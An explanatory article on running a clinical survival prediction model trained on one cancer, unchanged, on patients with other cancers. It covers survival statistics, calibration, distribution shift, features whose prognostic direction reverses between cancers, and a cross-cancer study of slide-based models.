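# Applying a clinical prediction model to a different disease without retraining: external validity, distribution shift and the evidence required

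## Prediction models, survival data and transfer without retraining

A clinical prediction model uses information about a patient, such as age, tumour stage, gene activity or the appearance of tissue under a microscope, to estimate how likely an outcome is, for example death within five years or the return of a cancer. Researchers usually build a model from patients with one disease (the source disease) and intend it for other patients with that disease. In a frozen transfer, they run the finished model on patients with a different disease (the target disease) without changing any of the model's parameters.

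In *Causal multi-modal AI for personalized chemosensitivity prediction*, Biswas, Berrevoets and colleagues (2026) used data from 9,141 patients with early breast cancer to develop a model that takes a microscope slide and routine clinical data as input. They then applied it unchanged to 6,692 patients with 16 other cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour data. They had not fitted the model to any outcomes from those cancers, but in 11 of the 16, patients with higher scores tended to die sooner.

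Using a model without retraining is appealing largely because outcome data accumulate slowly. *Weakly Semi-supervised Whole Slide Image Classification by Two-level Cross Consistency Supervision* (2025) used slides from 374 women with cervical cancer, labelled by whether each had died of the disease within three years. Such labels take long and careful follow-up to obtain. For many cancers, cohorts are also too small to train a survival model from scratch. *Tackling Small Sample Survival Analysis via Transfer Learning* (2025) addresses this shortage by training a model on other data and then adjusting it to the target patients, which still requires some target outcomes. A frozen model skips the adjustment. Cost is another reason for the appeal. Biswas and colleagues point out that the price and tissue demands of molecular testing limit access to the commercial prognostic tests for breast cancer,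 whereas pathologists already have the slides. A frozen model can be run without outcome data from the target disease, but checking it requires data on deaths and follow-up in that disease, and a cohort too small to train a model may also be too small to test one.

A false claim of successful transfer can harm patients. If a breast cancer model wrongly places a person with kidney cancer at low risk, that person may miss closer follow-up or further treatment. A person wrongly placed at high risk may undergo toxic treatment unnecessarily. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) warn that a model that loses accuracy in new patients can do harm and widen inequalities in care. They are discussing the usual case, in which a model is applied within one disease. The error can't be seen in the output, because a frozen model returns a score for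 any input in the right format.

### Six patients, worked by hand

Suppose a hospital runs a frozen breast cancer model on six patients with kidney cancer. The three patients with the highest scores form the high-risk group.

| Patient | Years followed | Status at last contact | Score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | died | 0.9 | high |
| 2 | 2 | died | 0.6 | high |
| 3 | 3 | alive, moved away | 0.4 | low |
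| 4 | 4 | died | 0.3 | low |
| 5 | 5 | died | 0.7 | high |
| 6 | 6 | alive, study ended | 0.2 | low |

Patient 3 is known only to have lived at least three years, so statisticians call the record censored. Survival methods count each patient for the time they were observed, because leaving patients 3 and 6 out would make the disease look deadlier than it is and treating them as permanent survivors would make it look milder. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I* that this requires people who drop out to be as likely to have a later event as those who stay. That condition fails if patient 3 moved away to enter a hospice.

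The Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the probability of surviving past each point in time. At every death it multiplies the running estimate by the share of patients at risk who came through:

S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all death times tⱼ up to t,

where dⱼ is the number of deaths at tⱼ and nⱼ the number still under observation just before. For all six patients the curve falls to 5/6 at year 1 and to 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.67 at year 2. Patient 3's departure causes no step, but it leaves three people at risk at year 4, so the next death takes the curve to 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.44, and the death at year 5 takes it to 0.22. Drawn by group, the high-risk curve drops to 0.67, 0.33 and 0 at years 1, 2 and 5, while the low-risk curve stays at 1 until year 4 and then falls to 0.5. The gap between the two curves is the survival separation that reports of a transfer usually display.

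With so few patients, a gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. The log-rank test compares the deaths observed in each group with the number expected if group membership made no difference. At year 1, three of the six patients at risk are in the high-risk group, so its expected share of the one death that year is 0.5. Its shares of the single deaths at years 2, 4 and 5 are 2/5, 1/3 and 1/2. These add up to 1.73 expected deaths, against 3 observed. The low-risk group has 2.27 expected deaths and 1 observed. Adding up (observed − expected)²/expected over the two groups gives 1.63, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20. This means that two groups with identical prospects would show a difference at least this large about one time in five.

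The test doesn't measure the size of the effect. Researchers report that as the hazard ratio (HR), the event rate in one group divided by the rate in the other at any moment of follow-up. The same counts give a rough estimate of (3/1.73)/(1/2.27) = 3.9. Researchers usually estimate the HR with the Cox model, in which a patient's hazard is h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx), where x is 1 for the high-risk group and 0 for the low-risk group. The baseline h₀(t) can take any shape, because the fitting procedure only compares, at each death, the person who died with everyone then at risk. However, the model assumes that the ratio exp(β) stays the same throughout follow-up. Here the estimated ratio is 4.0, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 40, so the data are compatible with anything from the high-risk group dying at less than half the rate of the low-risk group to it dying at forty times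 that rate.

Clark and colleagues work through a real trial of 164 lung cancer patients. Patients who received chemotherapy with their radiotherapy had 54 relapses, compared with 70.6 expected under the log-rank calculation, while those who received radiotherapy alone had 70, compared with 53.4 expected. The hazard ratio is 0.58, a much smaller effect than in the invented cohort, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

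Splitting patients into groups discards the differences between scores within a group, whereas the C-index uses them. It is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient given the higher risk has the event first, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A pair is comparable only if the data show which patient had the event first. *Enhancing Prognostic Signatures in Glioblastoma with Feature Selection and Regularised Cox Regression* gives the example of a patient censored at time 5 and another who dies at time 6. They are not comparable because the first might have died before or after the second.

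- Patient 1 died first and forms five comparable pairs. The score of 0.9 is the highest in all five.
- Patient 2 forms four pairs with those who lived longer. Three are in the right order; the pair with patient 5 (0.6 against 0.7) is not.
- Patient 3, censored at year 3, forms no pair with patients 4, 5 or 6, which removes three of the 15.
- Patient 4 forms two, one wrong (0.3 against patient 5's 0.7) and one right.
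- Patient 5 forms one with patient 6, in the right order.

The model ranks 10 of the 12 comparable pairs correctly, giving a C-index of 0.83. Reported alone, that would look excellent, but it comes from the same six people whose log-rank test could not exclude chance.

### What a good ranking leaves open

All of these measures concern discrimination, the ability to tell patients at higher risk from patients at lower risk. They do not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event rates. Suppose the hospital reads the six scores as probabilities of dying within two years. They add up to 3.1 expected deaths, but two patients died. Halving every score lowers the expected number to 1.55 but leaves the C-index at 0.83, because the patients' order stays the same. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (Ghawami, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose predicted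 chance of surviving five years is 30% when it should have been 60%. A tumour board might choose differently with the correct figure, yet the error would not be visible in the C-index.

A good ranking by risk also does not show who should receive a drug, since a high-risk patient may gain nothing from chemotherapy. A prognostic score estimates how a patient will fare with no treatment or with the standard one. A predictive score, in the narrow sense used in oncology, identifies patients who will benefit more from a particular treatment than otherwise comparable patients. *Genomic Biomarkers for Personalized Medicine* gives the standard example of breast tumours that overexpress the protein HER2, which are likely to respond to trastuzumab, a drug that blocks it.

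Biswas and colleagues tested whether their frozen model could rank patients by risk and by chemotherapy benefit in other cancers. The risk ranking carried over to 11 of 16 cancers, but the model ranked patients correctly by chemotherapy benefit in only 8 of 14. Coin tosses would get at least 8 of 14 right about 40% of the time, so the overall chemotherapy result is weak evidence.

### From the same patients to another disease

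Internal validation estimates how a model performs in the population that supplied its training data, typically by repeatedly fitting it on part of the data and testing it on the rest. It guards against overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one dataset. Collins and colleagues show how large this risk is using a model for death after trauma whose true C statistic, the equivalent of the C-index for yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.815. When they fitted the model to small samples and tested it on the same patients, the C statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

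External validation tests a model on patients from elsewhere, and external validity is the degree to which its performance holds in patients unlike those used to build it. The disease usually stays the same. *SurvFM enables tabular foundation models for right-censored survival prediction* (2026) used two public cohorts of patients with myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders, with 2,384 and 116 eligible records. The researchers fitted each model in one cohort and applied it to the other without refitting. Even this kind of validation is uncommon. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, cite evidence that fewer than half of new clinical models are ever externally validated and that performance generally drops in those that are. Their keyword search of the 2025 literature found 4,354 publications,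 of which 604 had abstracts describing an attempt at external validation.

There is no settled term for validating a model in a different disease. In *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023) divide external validation into temporal (the same setting, later), geographical (another place) and domain validation (another clinical context). Domain validation is the closest match, though most of their examples involve smaller differences than a change of disease, such as those between emergency and surgical patients or between adults and children. They do mention COVID-19 models that researchers had developed for related respiratory diagnoses. They also cite a large study of cardiovascular models, which performed better in closely related cohorts than in distant ones, and they accept that some tools, such as a model for prostate biopsy,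 have little or no use outside their domain.

Cowley, Farewell and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, hold that the more the new patients differ from the original ones, the stronger the test of generalisability. Passing such a test in another disease does not show that a model will work everywhere. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that even within a single disease, a favourable result in one new population shows how the model performed there and cannot make it "externally valid" in general. A favourable result in kidney cancer, for example, is evidence about kidney cancer patients at the hospitals and in the years studied.

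### What shifts when the disease changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the training (source) and target populations in inputs, outcomes or the relation between them. Here x denotes a patient's inputs, y denotes the outcome (death within five years, for instance), and p_S and p_T denote the distributions in the source and target populations.

**A change in p(x)**, or covariate shift, means that p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. If the model has captured p(y|x) correctly over the whole age range, each prediction remains correct. The C-index can still fall, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. It therefore depends on case mix, the make-up of a cohort in age, stage, severity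 and other characteristics that affect risk.

**A change in p(y)**, or label shift: p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p(x|y) stays the same. A disease may be commoner at one hospital than at another although its symptoms look identical at both. Here Bayes' rule gives an exact result. If π is the overall share of patients who have the event, then

odds_T(y|x) = odds_S(y|x) × [π_T/(1 − π_T)] / [π_S/(1 − π_S)].

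The multiplier is the same for every patient, so the ranking of patients does not change, but every predicted probability is wrong. If 10% of patients die in the source population and 40% in the target, the multiplier is 6. A patient whose risk is 20% according to the frozen model (odds of 0.25) then has a true risk of 60% (odds of 1.5).

**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x) between source and target, p_S(y|x) ≠ p_T(y|x), so the same inputs go with a different outlook. Butler and colleagues point to revised treatment protocols as an example. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis (2024)* describes a diagnostic case, in which a patchy, hazy pattern on a chest X-ray that doctors before 2020 would have labelled bacterial pneumonia might afterwards mean COVID-19. Concept shift can distort the predicted probabilities, and it can also make the frozen model rank patients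 backwards if a feature that signals danger in the source disease is harmless or protective in the target.

Each of these definitions describes a single change, but a change of disease usually brings all of them. Kidney tumours arise from different tissue than breast tumours, so their gene activity and tissue slides differ. Death rates and treatments differ too. Hormone therapy is standard in hormone-receptor-positive breast cancer and changes the survival associated with a given tumour profile, but it has no such role in kidney cancer. Butler and colleagues consider joint shifts more common than not in healthcare, even when the disease stays the same.

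Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, tested how well models transferred between six cohorts from the United States, Europe and Japan, all of patients who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. The more two cohorts differed in inputs and outcomes, the worse the calibration, with a rank correlation of 0.61 among patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 among those who also had chemotherapy. The comparisons reuse the same six cohorts, so they are not independent. Calibration worsened even though all the patients shared a diagnosis and an operation, which would not be true in a transfer to another disease.

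This scheme does not cover a change in the set of possible outcomes. Many published models assign classes instead of risks, and the natural measure for them is accuracy, the share of patients placed in the correct class. A breast cancer model, for example, may sort tumours into subtypes such as Luminal A and Basal-like. No kidney tumour truly belongs to either subtype, so no prediction can be correct and accuracy has no meaningful value. Fan, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran a breast subtype model on 314 kidney cancer patients and entered "N/A" for the number of kidney classes. Researchers in this position instead test whether the groups formed by the model differ in survival. This test is much easier to pass, because the groups need to differ only on average, whereas accuracy depends on whether each patient's class is correct. Sorting the same patients by age or tumour stage would often produce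 such a difference too.

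## Judging in advance whether two diseases share enough for a transfer

A frozen model will rank patients correctly in the target disease as long as average risk there rises with the score. This depends on which features most affect the score and whether they are related to survival in the same way in both diseases. Researchers can look up much of this before running the model.

### The ranking condition

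Let s(x) be the frozen score of a patient with inputs x, and let r_T(x) be that patient's true risk in the target disease, for example the probability of dying within five years. The average risk among target patients with the same score is

m_T(s) = E_T[r_T(x) | s(x) = s].

If m_T(s) rises with s, patients who have the event tend to score higher than those who do not, and the C statistic is above 0.5. This holds even if m_T(s) differs from the model's probability, which is why label shift does not change the ranking.

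A score may transfer poorly if some of its features relate differently to risk in the target disease. An example is the score s = 0.6A + 0.8B, where A measures how fast the tumour cells divide and B might be the density of one kind of immune cell. Both are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations from the average, and for now they are unrelated to each other. Both raise the risk in the source disease, but in the target disease the log hazard is aA − bB, with a and b positive, so a higher B lowers the risk.

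The average log-hazard among target patients with score s is (0.6a − 0.8b) × s. Higher scores still mean higher average risk if 0.6a is larger than 0.8b, so the effect of A must be more than about 1.33 times the effect of B. If the ratio is lower than that, the ranking reverses.

| Effect of A (a) | Protective effect of B (b) | 0.6a − 0.8b | Patient pairs in the right order of true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
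| 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.24 | 59% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.10 | 45% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 35% |

The last column is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the score and the true log-hazard. An observed C-index would lie closer to 0.5, because chance also affects who dies first. Equal effects are enough to reverse the ranking, because B has the larger weight.

Even in the first row, which most researchers would call a successful transfer, the model ranks two in five pairs of patients in the wrong order. For example, a patient who is two standard deviations above average on A and average on B scores 1.2, while a patient who is average on A and two standard deviations above average on B scores 1.6, so the model places the second patient at higher risk. In the target disease their log-hazards are 1.6 and −0.6, so the first patient's hazard is about nine times the second's.

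The result also depends on who is in the cohort. If B varies half as much among the target patients as A does, the condition relaxes to a > 0.33b, and if B varies twice as much, it tightens to a > 5.33b. If the features have a correlation of 0.5, the condition is a > 1.1b, and if the correlation is −0.5, it is a > 2.5b. The same frozen score can therefore rank patients with the same disease correctly at one hospital and backwards at another. A researcher could flip a reversed score, but only after seeing the target outcomes, and the result would no longer be a test of the frozen model.

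*The prognostic landscape of genes and infiltrating immune cells across human cancers* (Gentles, Newman and colleagues, 2015) combines two genes in a score of this form, 0.243 × FOXM1 − 0.169 × KLRB1. FOXM1 helps drive cell division, and KLRB1 is a marker of certain T cells and natural killer cells, which are immune cells. Gentles and colleagues set the weights on eight datasets and applied them without adjustment to TCGA, where the score still predicted survival. If KLRB1 were harmful in another cancer, the reasoning above suggests that the ranking would hold as long as KLRB1's effect stayed below 1.44 times that of FOXM1. The evidence for the score is a little weaker than it looks, because they derived the weights only from cancers in which the pair of genes had already reached significance in at least two datasets.

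### Biology that several cancers share

The idea that one score might work in several cancers goes back to the mid-2000s, when researchers proposed two such scores, each based on the combined activity of a list of genes (a gene signature). The wound-response signature rested on the theory that an aggressive tumour resembles a wound that does not heal. To find its genes, researchers exposed fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, to blood serum and recorded which genes responded. The chromosomal-instability signature used genes whose activity rose with the extent of chromosome abnormalities in a tumour. Both signatures predicted outcome in more than one cancer.

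Later surveys confirmed that cancers share prognostic signals, but they suggest that much of the success comes simply from measuring cell division. Gentles and colleagues analysed about 18,000 tumours of 39 types and found two dominant groups of genes. One group, active in dividing cells, was associated with shorter survival in many solid tumours. The other reflected immune cells in the tumour and was associated with longer survival. In *Genome-wide identification and analysis of prognostic features in human cancers*, Smith and Sheltzer (2022) tested about three million combinations of feature and cancer type in TCGA. The activity of cell-division genes was again the most consistent predictor of early death. It also correlated with how fast cancer cell lines double in the laboratory and how many dividing cells pathologists had counted in the tumours.

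A signature that contains many cell-division genes will therefore predict survival in many cancers whatever its designers meant it to measure, and even randomly chosen genes often do. Chromosomal instability is still relevant, because Smith and Sheltzer found that 30% of the 100 strongest markers in the average cancer were gains or losses of stretches of chromosome, which measure it directly. The wound theory also has some support. High levels of PAI1, a protein that slows the breakdown of blood clots and of the scaffold around cells, predicted poor outcome in 18 of 33 cancers. This makes remodelling of the stroma, the supporting tissue of a tumour, a plausible shared process, though a single protein is weak evidence.

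Loss of differentiation is another candidate. As a tumour becomes more aggressive, its cells lose the characteristics of the tissue they came from. Smith and Sheltzer found that the genes that fix a cell's identity during development were often silenced in tumours with a poor outlook and in high-grade tumours. Pathologists can see some signs of lost differentiation under the microscope. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cancer Knowledge Transfer in WSI-based Prognosis Prediction*, trained models on slides of one cancer and applied them to slides of others. They attribute successful transfers partly to patterns that many tumours share, such as large, irregular nuclei and blurred borders between tumour and normal tissue.

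None of these signals is universal. About two-thirds of the prognostic genes in the survey by Gentles and colleagues were prognostic in more than one cancer, significantly more than expected by chance. But a gene needed to be prognostic in only two of the 39 cancers to count, even if it predicted better outcomes in one and worse outcomes in the other. Smith and Sheltzer found no feature that was prognostic in all 33 cancers. The most widespread gene-activity marker, the cell-division gene PLK1, was prognostic in 18. *A pan-cancer analysis of prognostic genes* (Anaya, Reon and colleagues, 2016) compared 16 cancers and found that the most significant individual genes differed from one cancer to the next, although groups of related cancers shared broader sets of genes. The biology that cancers share in general is therefore weak evidence of how much a particular pair shares.

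Developers also cannot tell from a model trained on one cancer which of its features are general. Thedinga and Herwig (2021), in *A gradient tree boosting and network propagation derived pan-cancer survival network*, trained separate models for 25 cancers and one joint model on all of them. The separate models used 46,642 genes in total and the joint model used 12,082, nearly all of which also appeared in the separate models. Single-cancer models contain the general features, but mixed with many that matter in only one disease. Gentles and colleagues found that their selection of general genes kept improving until they had sampled about 30 cancer types.

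A shared driver mutation is weak evidence that two cancers will behave alike, because a gene can be essential to a tumour's growth without predicting which patients will die early. Smith and Sheltzer tested 31 well-established cancer-driving genes in all 33 cancers. A mutation predicted worse survival in fewer than 1% of the 1,023 combinations, no more often than mutations in other genes did.

### Other reasons why the groups may differ

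A frozen model may separate high-risk from low-risk patients in a new cancer for reasons that have little to do with tumour biology. Smith and Sheltzer found that older age and more advanced stage and grade predicted shorter survival regardless of cancer type. A breast cancer model that had learned only to recognise gene activity typical of old age would therefore rank kidney cancer patients better than chance, but a hospital could get the same ranking from their dates of birth. A model that detected only general frailty would also rank them better than chance, especially if the outcome was death from any cause.

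It is debatable how much of the prognostic signal comes from factors such as age and stage. When Smith and Sheltzer added age, sex, stage and grade to their models, the results for individual features hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.95 between adjusted and unadjusted results within a cancer type. This suggests that age and stage do not explain the prognostic value of most single markers. A complex model could still depend on them, because it can combine thousands of weak correlates of age and stage into one strong predictor.

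Gentles and colleagues show how researchers can check whether frailty explains a predictor's link to survival. In several solid tumours, patients with many plasma cells (immune cells that make antibodies) in the tumour lived longer, and those with many neutrophils (another type of white blood cell) died sooner. To test whether the cell counts merely reflected patients' general health, the researchers looked at lung cancer patients who had also had blood tests around the time of surgery. Immune cell levels in the blood did not correlate with those in the tumour and did not predict survival, but the ratio of neutrophils to plasma cells in the tumour did predict survival. This makes general health a less likely explanation, at least in lung cancer.

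Artefacts are features of the sample rather than of the disease. Large tumours often contain dead tissue, and poorly preserved tissue yields damaged RNA and blurred slides. If such samples come more often from very ill patients, a model that detects poor tissue will separate patients by survival in almost any cancer. Gentles and colleagues checked whether neutrophils were just a marker of dead tissue and found no relationship between the two in the datasets that recorded dead tissue. Liu and colleagues looked at which parts of colorectal cancer slides received the most weight from a model trained on another cancer. These were often tumour and stroma, as in the model trained on colorectal cancer itself, but sometimes irrelevant areas such as muscle. The examples are a few selected slides, so we cannot tell from them how common the problem is.

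A suspiciously uniform result can also point to an artefact. In *Survival Genie, a web platform for survival analysis*, Dwivedi, Mumme and colleagues (2022) related 50 standard gene sets, covering processes from inflammation to metabolism, to survival in dozens of cancer datasets. The sets were consistently associated with good survival in childhood lymphoblastic leukaemia and with poor survival in low-grade glioma, a brain tumour. They suggest that the leukaemia's low relapse rate might explain this. But a hazard ratio compares patients with the same disease, so a low overall relapse rate cannot raise or lower it. A property of whole samples, such as the proportion of tumour cells or the quality of the RNA, seems at least as likely an explanation, although they did not test this.

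Shared biology, frailty and artefacts can all produce the same gap between two survival curves. Researchers who report a transfer usually take the gap as evidence that the model has captured a process common to both diseases, but it supports that conclusion only if shared biology produced it.

### Features that change sign

Many features of real tumours behave like B in the worked example. In Smith and Sheltzer's analysis, mutations in TP53, a gene that normally restrains tumour growth, predicted worse outcomes in ten cancers but longer survival in glioblastoma and squamous cell lung cancer. Cell division is not a safe choice for A either, because Gentles and colleagues found that proliferation genes did not predict worse survival in colon cancer or acute myeloid leukaemia.

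The relationship between gene activity and survival can differ greatly between cancers, as shown in the Human Pathology Atlas, a catalogue that Uhlén and colleagues established in 2017. According to *Identification of Prognostic Organic Cation and Anion Transporters in Different Cancer Entities*, the original atlas listed 57 prognostic genes for testicular cancer and 5,964 for kidney cancer, probably partly because few patients die of testicular cancer. In the 2024 update by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, *The Human Pathology Atlas for deciphering the prognostic features of human cancers*, high activity was associated with longer survival for 87.3% of the prognostic genes in clear cell kidney cancer, the most common kind of kidney cancer, but with shorter survival for 92.3% of those in liver cancer. High activity of ISG20, an antiviral gene, was associated with longer survival in ovarian cancer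 and melanoma but shorter survival in glioblastoma and clear cell kidney cancer.

Yuan and colleagues divided patients at whichever level of gene activity gave the lowest p-value, which inflates the number of apparently prognostic genes. However, the pattern in kidney and liver cancer was largely replicated in a second cohort of each, with correlations between the two cohorts' results of 0.64 for kidney and 0.66 for liver. For colon cancer, few genes were prognostic in both cohorts. If a gene's relation to survival is that inconsistent between cohorts of the same disease, there is little basis for predicting it in another disease.

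The best-known reversal concerns CD8+ T cells, immune cells that can kill tumour cells directly. The review *The clinical role of the TME in solid cancer* concludes that high densities of these cells are associated with good outcomes in the vast majority of tumour types, and that kidney cancer is the best-studied exception. A more recent review, *Characteristics of the tumor microenvironment and potential immunotherapy strategies*, cites a meta-analysis of 124 studies that reached the same conclusion about kidney cancer.

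Blessin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic role of proliferating CD8+ cytotoxic Tcells in human cancers*, made the most direct comparison by counting these cells in six cancers with a single method. High densities were associated with longer survival in colorectal cancer (1,107 samples, p = 0.0028) and shorter survival in kidney cancer (642 samples, p = 0.033). Differences in laboratory technique cannot explain the contrast. Tumour grade might explain some of it, since the average density in kidney cancer rose from 395 cells per square millimetre in the lowest grade to 1,172 in the highest. The counts also came from only one spot of tissue per tumour, 0.6 mm across.

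Other studies of clear cell kidney cancer disagree with one another:

- *High level of EZH2 expression is linked to high density* reports shorter survival with high CD8+ density among 770 patients.
- *The relationship between T-lymphocyte infiltration, stage, tumour grade and survival* found, in 2003, that a different type of T cell predicted death from the cancer and that CD8+ cells did not.
- *Molecular Profiling of Primary versus Paired Asynchronous Metastatic Clear Cell Renal Cell* found no significant effect of CD8+ cells alone after adjustment for age, sex, grade and stage.
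- *Non-Metastatic Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma Immune Cell Infiltration Heterogeneity* points the opposite way. Among 83 patients with large tumours that had not spread, those whose disease did not progress had more CD8+ cells (196 against 129 per square millimetre, p = 0.005).
- *Tumor-Infiltrated CD8+ T Cell 10-Gene Signature* also found longer survival with more CD8+ cells, but estimated their number from gene activity instead of counting them.

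One proposed explanation for why a simple count of CD8+ T cells gives inconsistent results is that the cells can be present but exhausted, with their ability to kill worn out by long exposure to the tumour. The same count could then occur in an active immune response or a spent one. Komahashi, Horaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Tumor-reactive TCRs within exhausted TILs reveal cancer type-specific immune landscapes*, examined T cells from 15 patients with clear cell kidney cancer and found that larger tumours had a higher share of exhausted cells among their CD8+ cells (correlation 0.77). With so few patients, this is only suggestive. The 2026 review *Refining Prognostic Stratification in Clear Cell Renal Cell Carcinoma* also describes the density of these cells as insufficient as a prognostic measure on its own.

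The literature therefore rules out assuming that CD8+ cells are protective in kidney cancer, as a model trained on colorectal cancer would imply, but it does not justify a rule that they are harmful there. Someone planning a transfer does not know the sign of b, so the safest models are those whose ranking would hold whether b is positive or negative.

### Questions to answer before running the model

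Judging a transfer in advance means asking whether both diseases share a mechanism and whether the model depends on it. The developer can list the features that contribute most to the score and look up how each relates to survival in the target disease, ideally in more than one cohort. With rough effect sizes, the developer can then use the calculation for A and B to judge whether the ranking is likely to hold. For a neural network that reads slides, such a list may not exist, but the developer can still test whether the score tracks something known, such as the rate of cell division, without survival data from the target disease.

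The inputs must also measure the same thing in both diseases. A breast cancer model may use oestrogen-receptor status, which pathologists do not routinely assess in kidney cancer. A mismatch is less obvious when an input has the same name in both diseases but comes from a different procedure. For example, some researchers counted CD8+ cells under the microscope, while others inferred them from gene activity. Scaling can also cause problems. Gentles and colleagues standardised each gene within each cohort, so a patient's score depended partly on who else was in the dataset. To score a single new patient, a hospital needs a fixed reference.

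A measurement can have similar values in two diseases but relate differently to outcome. *PRECOG update* (Benard, Lalgudi and colleagues, 2025) compared adult and childhood cancers. The average proportions of 22 types of immune cell were similar in the two groups (correlation 0.78), but their associations with survival were uncorrelated. Neutrophils were the only type consistently associated with worse survival in both.

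The outcome should also be of the same kind. Smith and Sheltzer used death from any cause in 24 cancers but time to progression in the other nine, including breast and prostate cancer, because too few of those patients had died during the study. If a researcher trains a model on progression of breast cancer and tests it on deaths from any cause in kidney cancer, both the disease and the meaning of "high risk" change, and frailty has more influence on the result. Liu and colleagues used death from the cancer itself in all their cohorts, which reduces this problem but relies on accurate records of the cause of death.

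Treatment is the hardest of these conditions to satisfy, because it can change which features predict survival even within one disease. *Resistance to cancer immunotherapy in metastatic renal cell carcinoma* describes a trial in advanced kidney cancer in which high CD8+ infiltration was associated with earlier progression in patients who took sunitinib, a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels, but not in patients who received an immunotherapy combination. The review also cites 324 patients on another immunotherapy drug in whom the highest infiltration predicted earlier progression, so the type of treatment does not fully explain the difference.

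Across many cancers, Benard and colleagues compared the genes' associations with outcome in patients given immunotherapy with the same associations in an older, mostly pre-immunotherapy collection, and found a correlation of only 0.3. Two types of immune cell, M1 macrophages and mast cells, were associated with better outcomes in the older data but worse outcomes under immunotherapy. TCGA also consists largely of patients treated before these drugs became common. A transfer that succeeds in TCGA may therefore fail in patients who start treatment today, and published effect sizes from that period are a poor guide to the signs of a and b in current patients.

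## What transfers between cancers have achieved

Biswas and colleagues ran one breast cancer model on 16 other cancers, and Fan, Yin and colleagues ran another on kidney cancer. Reports like these are a poor guide to how often transfers succeed, because each tests a model from a single cancer and researchers are more likely to publish transfers that worked. Running many models on many cancers and reporting all the results is more informative. Liu and colleagues did this with tissue slides, in a study they call CROPKT.

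### Thirteen slide models on one another's cancers

Liu and colleagues gathered 11,188 slides from 9,190 TCGA patients with 26 cancers. They trained a separate model for each of the 13 cancers in which the cohort had more than 200 patients and more than 5% of them had died of the disease. In each model, an existing image network, trained on slides from outside TCGA, converts every small patch of a slide into 1,536 numbers. A much smaller network weights the patches and combines them into one risk score. They trained only this second network on survival data. They then ran each model, without retraining, on the other 12 cancers, for a total of 156 transfers.

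For each target cancer, researchers chose the model trained on another cancer that performed best on one set of target patients, then tested it without retraining on other patients with the target cancer. The chosen models had an average C-index of 0.598, compared with 0.661 for models trained on the target cancer. They therefore kept about 61% of the target-trained models' advantage over chance, which is a C-index of 0.5.

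| Target cancer | Patients | Best-chosen foreign model, frozen | Model trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney | 880 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Liver | 355 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Breast | 1,035 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Womb lining | 504 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Brain (glioma) | 841 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Stomach and oesophagus | 512 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Head and neck | 427 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Colon and rectum | 568 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
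| Skin melanoma | 412 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Bladder | 372 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Sarcoma | 248 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Lung | 848 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Cervix | 266 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Results for individual cancers differed widely from the average. In kidney cancer the frozen model kept only a third of the advantage over chance, and in liver cancer less than a fifth. The foreign model scored higher in lung and cervical cancer, but only by about 0.02, while results varied by about 0.05 between the five test subsets of patients. For cohorts of fewer than about 300 patients, including the cervical cancer cohort, the researchers also redrew the subsets until the results were reasonably stable, so even that variation probably understates the uncertainty.

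Liu and colleagues also trained new models on small samples of patients with the target cancer. The average C-index was 0.572 with 32 patients and 0.598 with 96. The frozen models also averaged 0.598, so a well-chosen model from another cancer was about as good, on average, as a new one trained on 96 patients. In liver cancer, the frozen model did much worse than a new model trained on just 32 patients, which reached 0.63.

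These figures are for a well-chosen source, and choosing it required outcomes from the target disease, which a hospital without follow-up data would not have. Averaging the predictions of all 13 models avoids the choice and gave 0.615 across the 13 cancers, but those models included the one trained on the target cancer.

Transfer failed most clearly in sarcoma and melanoma. Most models trained on other cancers did not work in either disease, and the average of all 13 models scored 0.44 in sarcoma and 0.50 in melanoma. This may be partly because slides contain little usable information about survival in these diseases, since even the models trained on sarcoma and melanoma reached only 0.53 and 0.57.

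Liu and colleagues used a regression to test four possible predictors of successful transfer: the source model's C-index (how well it ranks patients) on its own cancer, the C-index of the target cancer's own model, the similarity of the two cancers in average survival over ten years, and the similarity of their slides as measured by the image network. The target model's C-index and slide similarity were significant predictors. Survival similarity and the source model's C-index were not, although better source models tended to transfer better (correlation 0.51).

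Slide similarity is the only one of the two significant factors that is useful in advance, because calculating the target's own C-index requires target outcomes. The similarity measure is rough because the researchers took distances from a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which keeps similar slides together but does not preserve the distances between separate clusters. The regression also reuses the same 13 models and cohorts many times, so its p-values are probably too small.

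### The best of thirteen models

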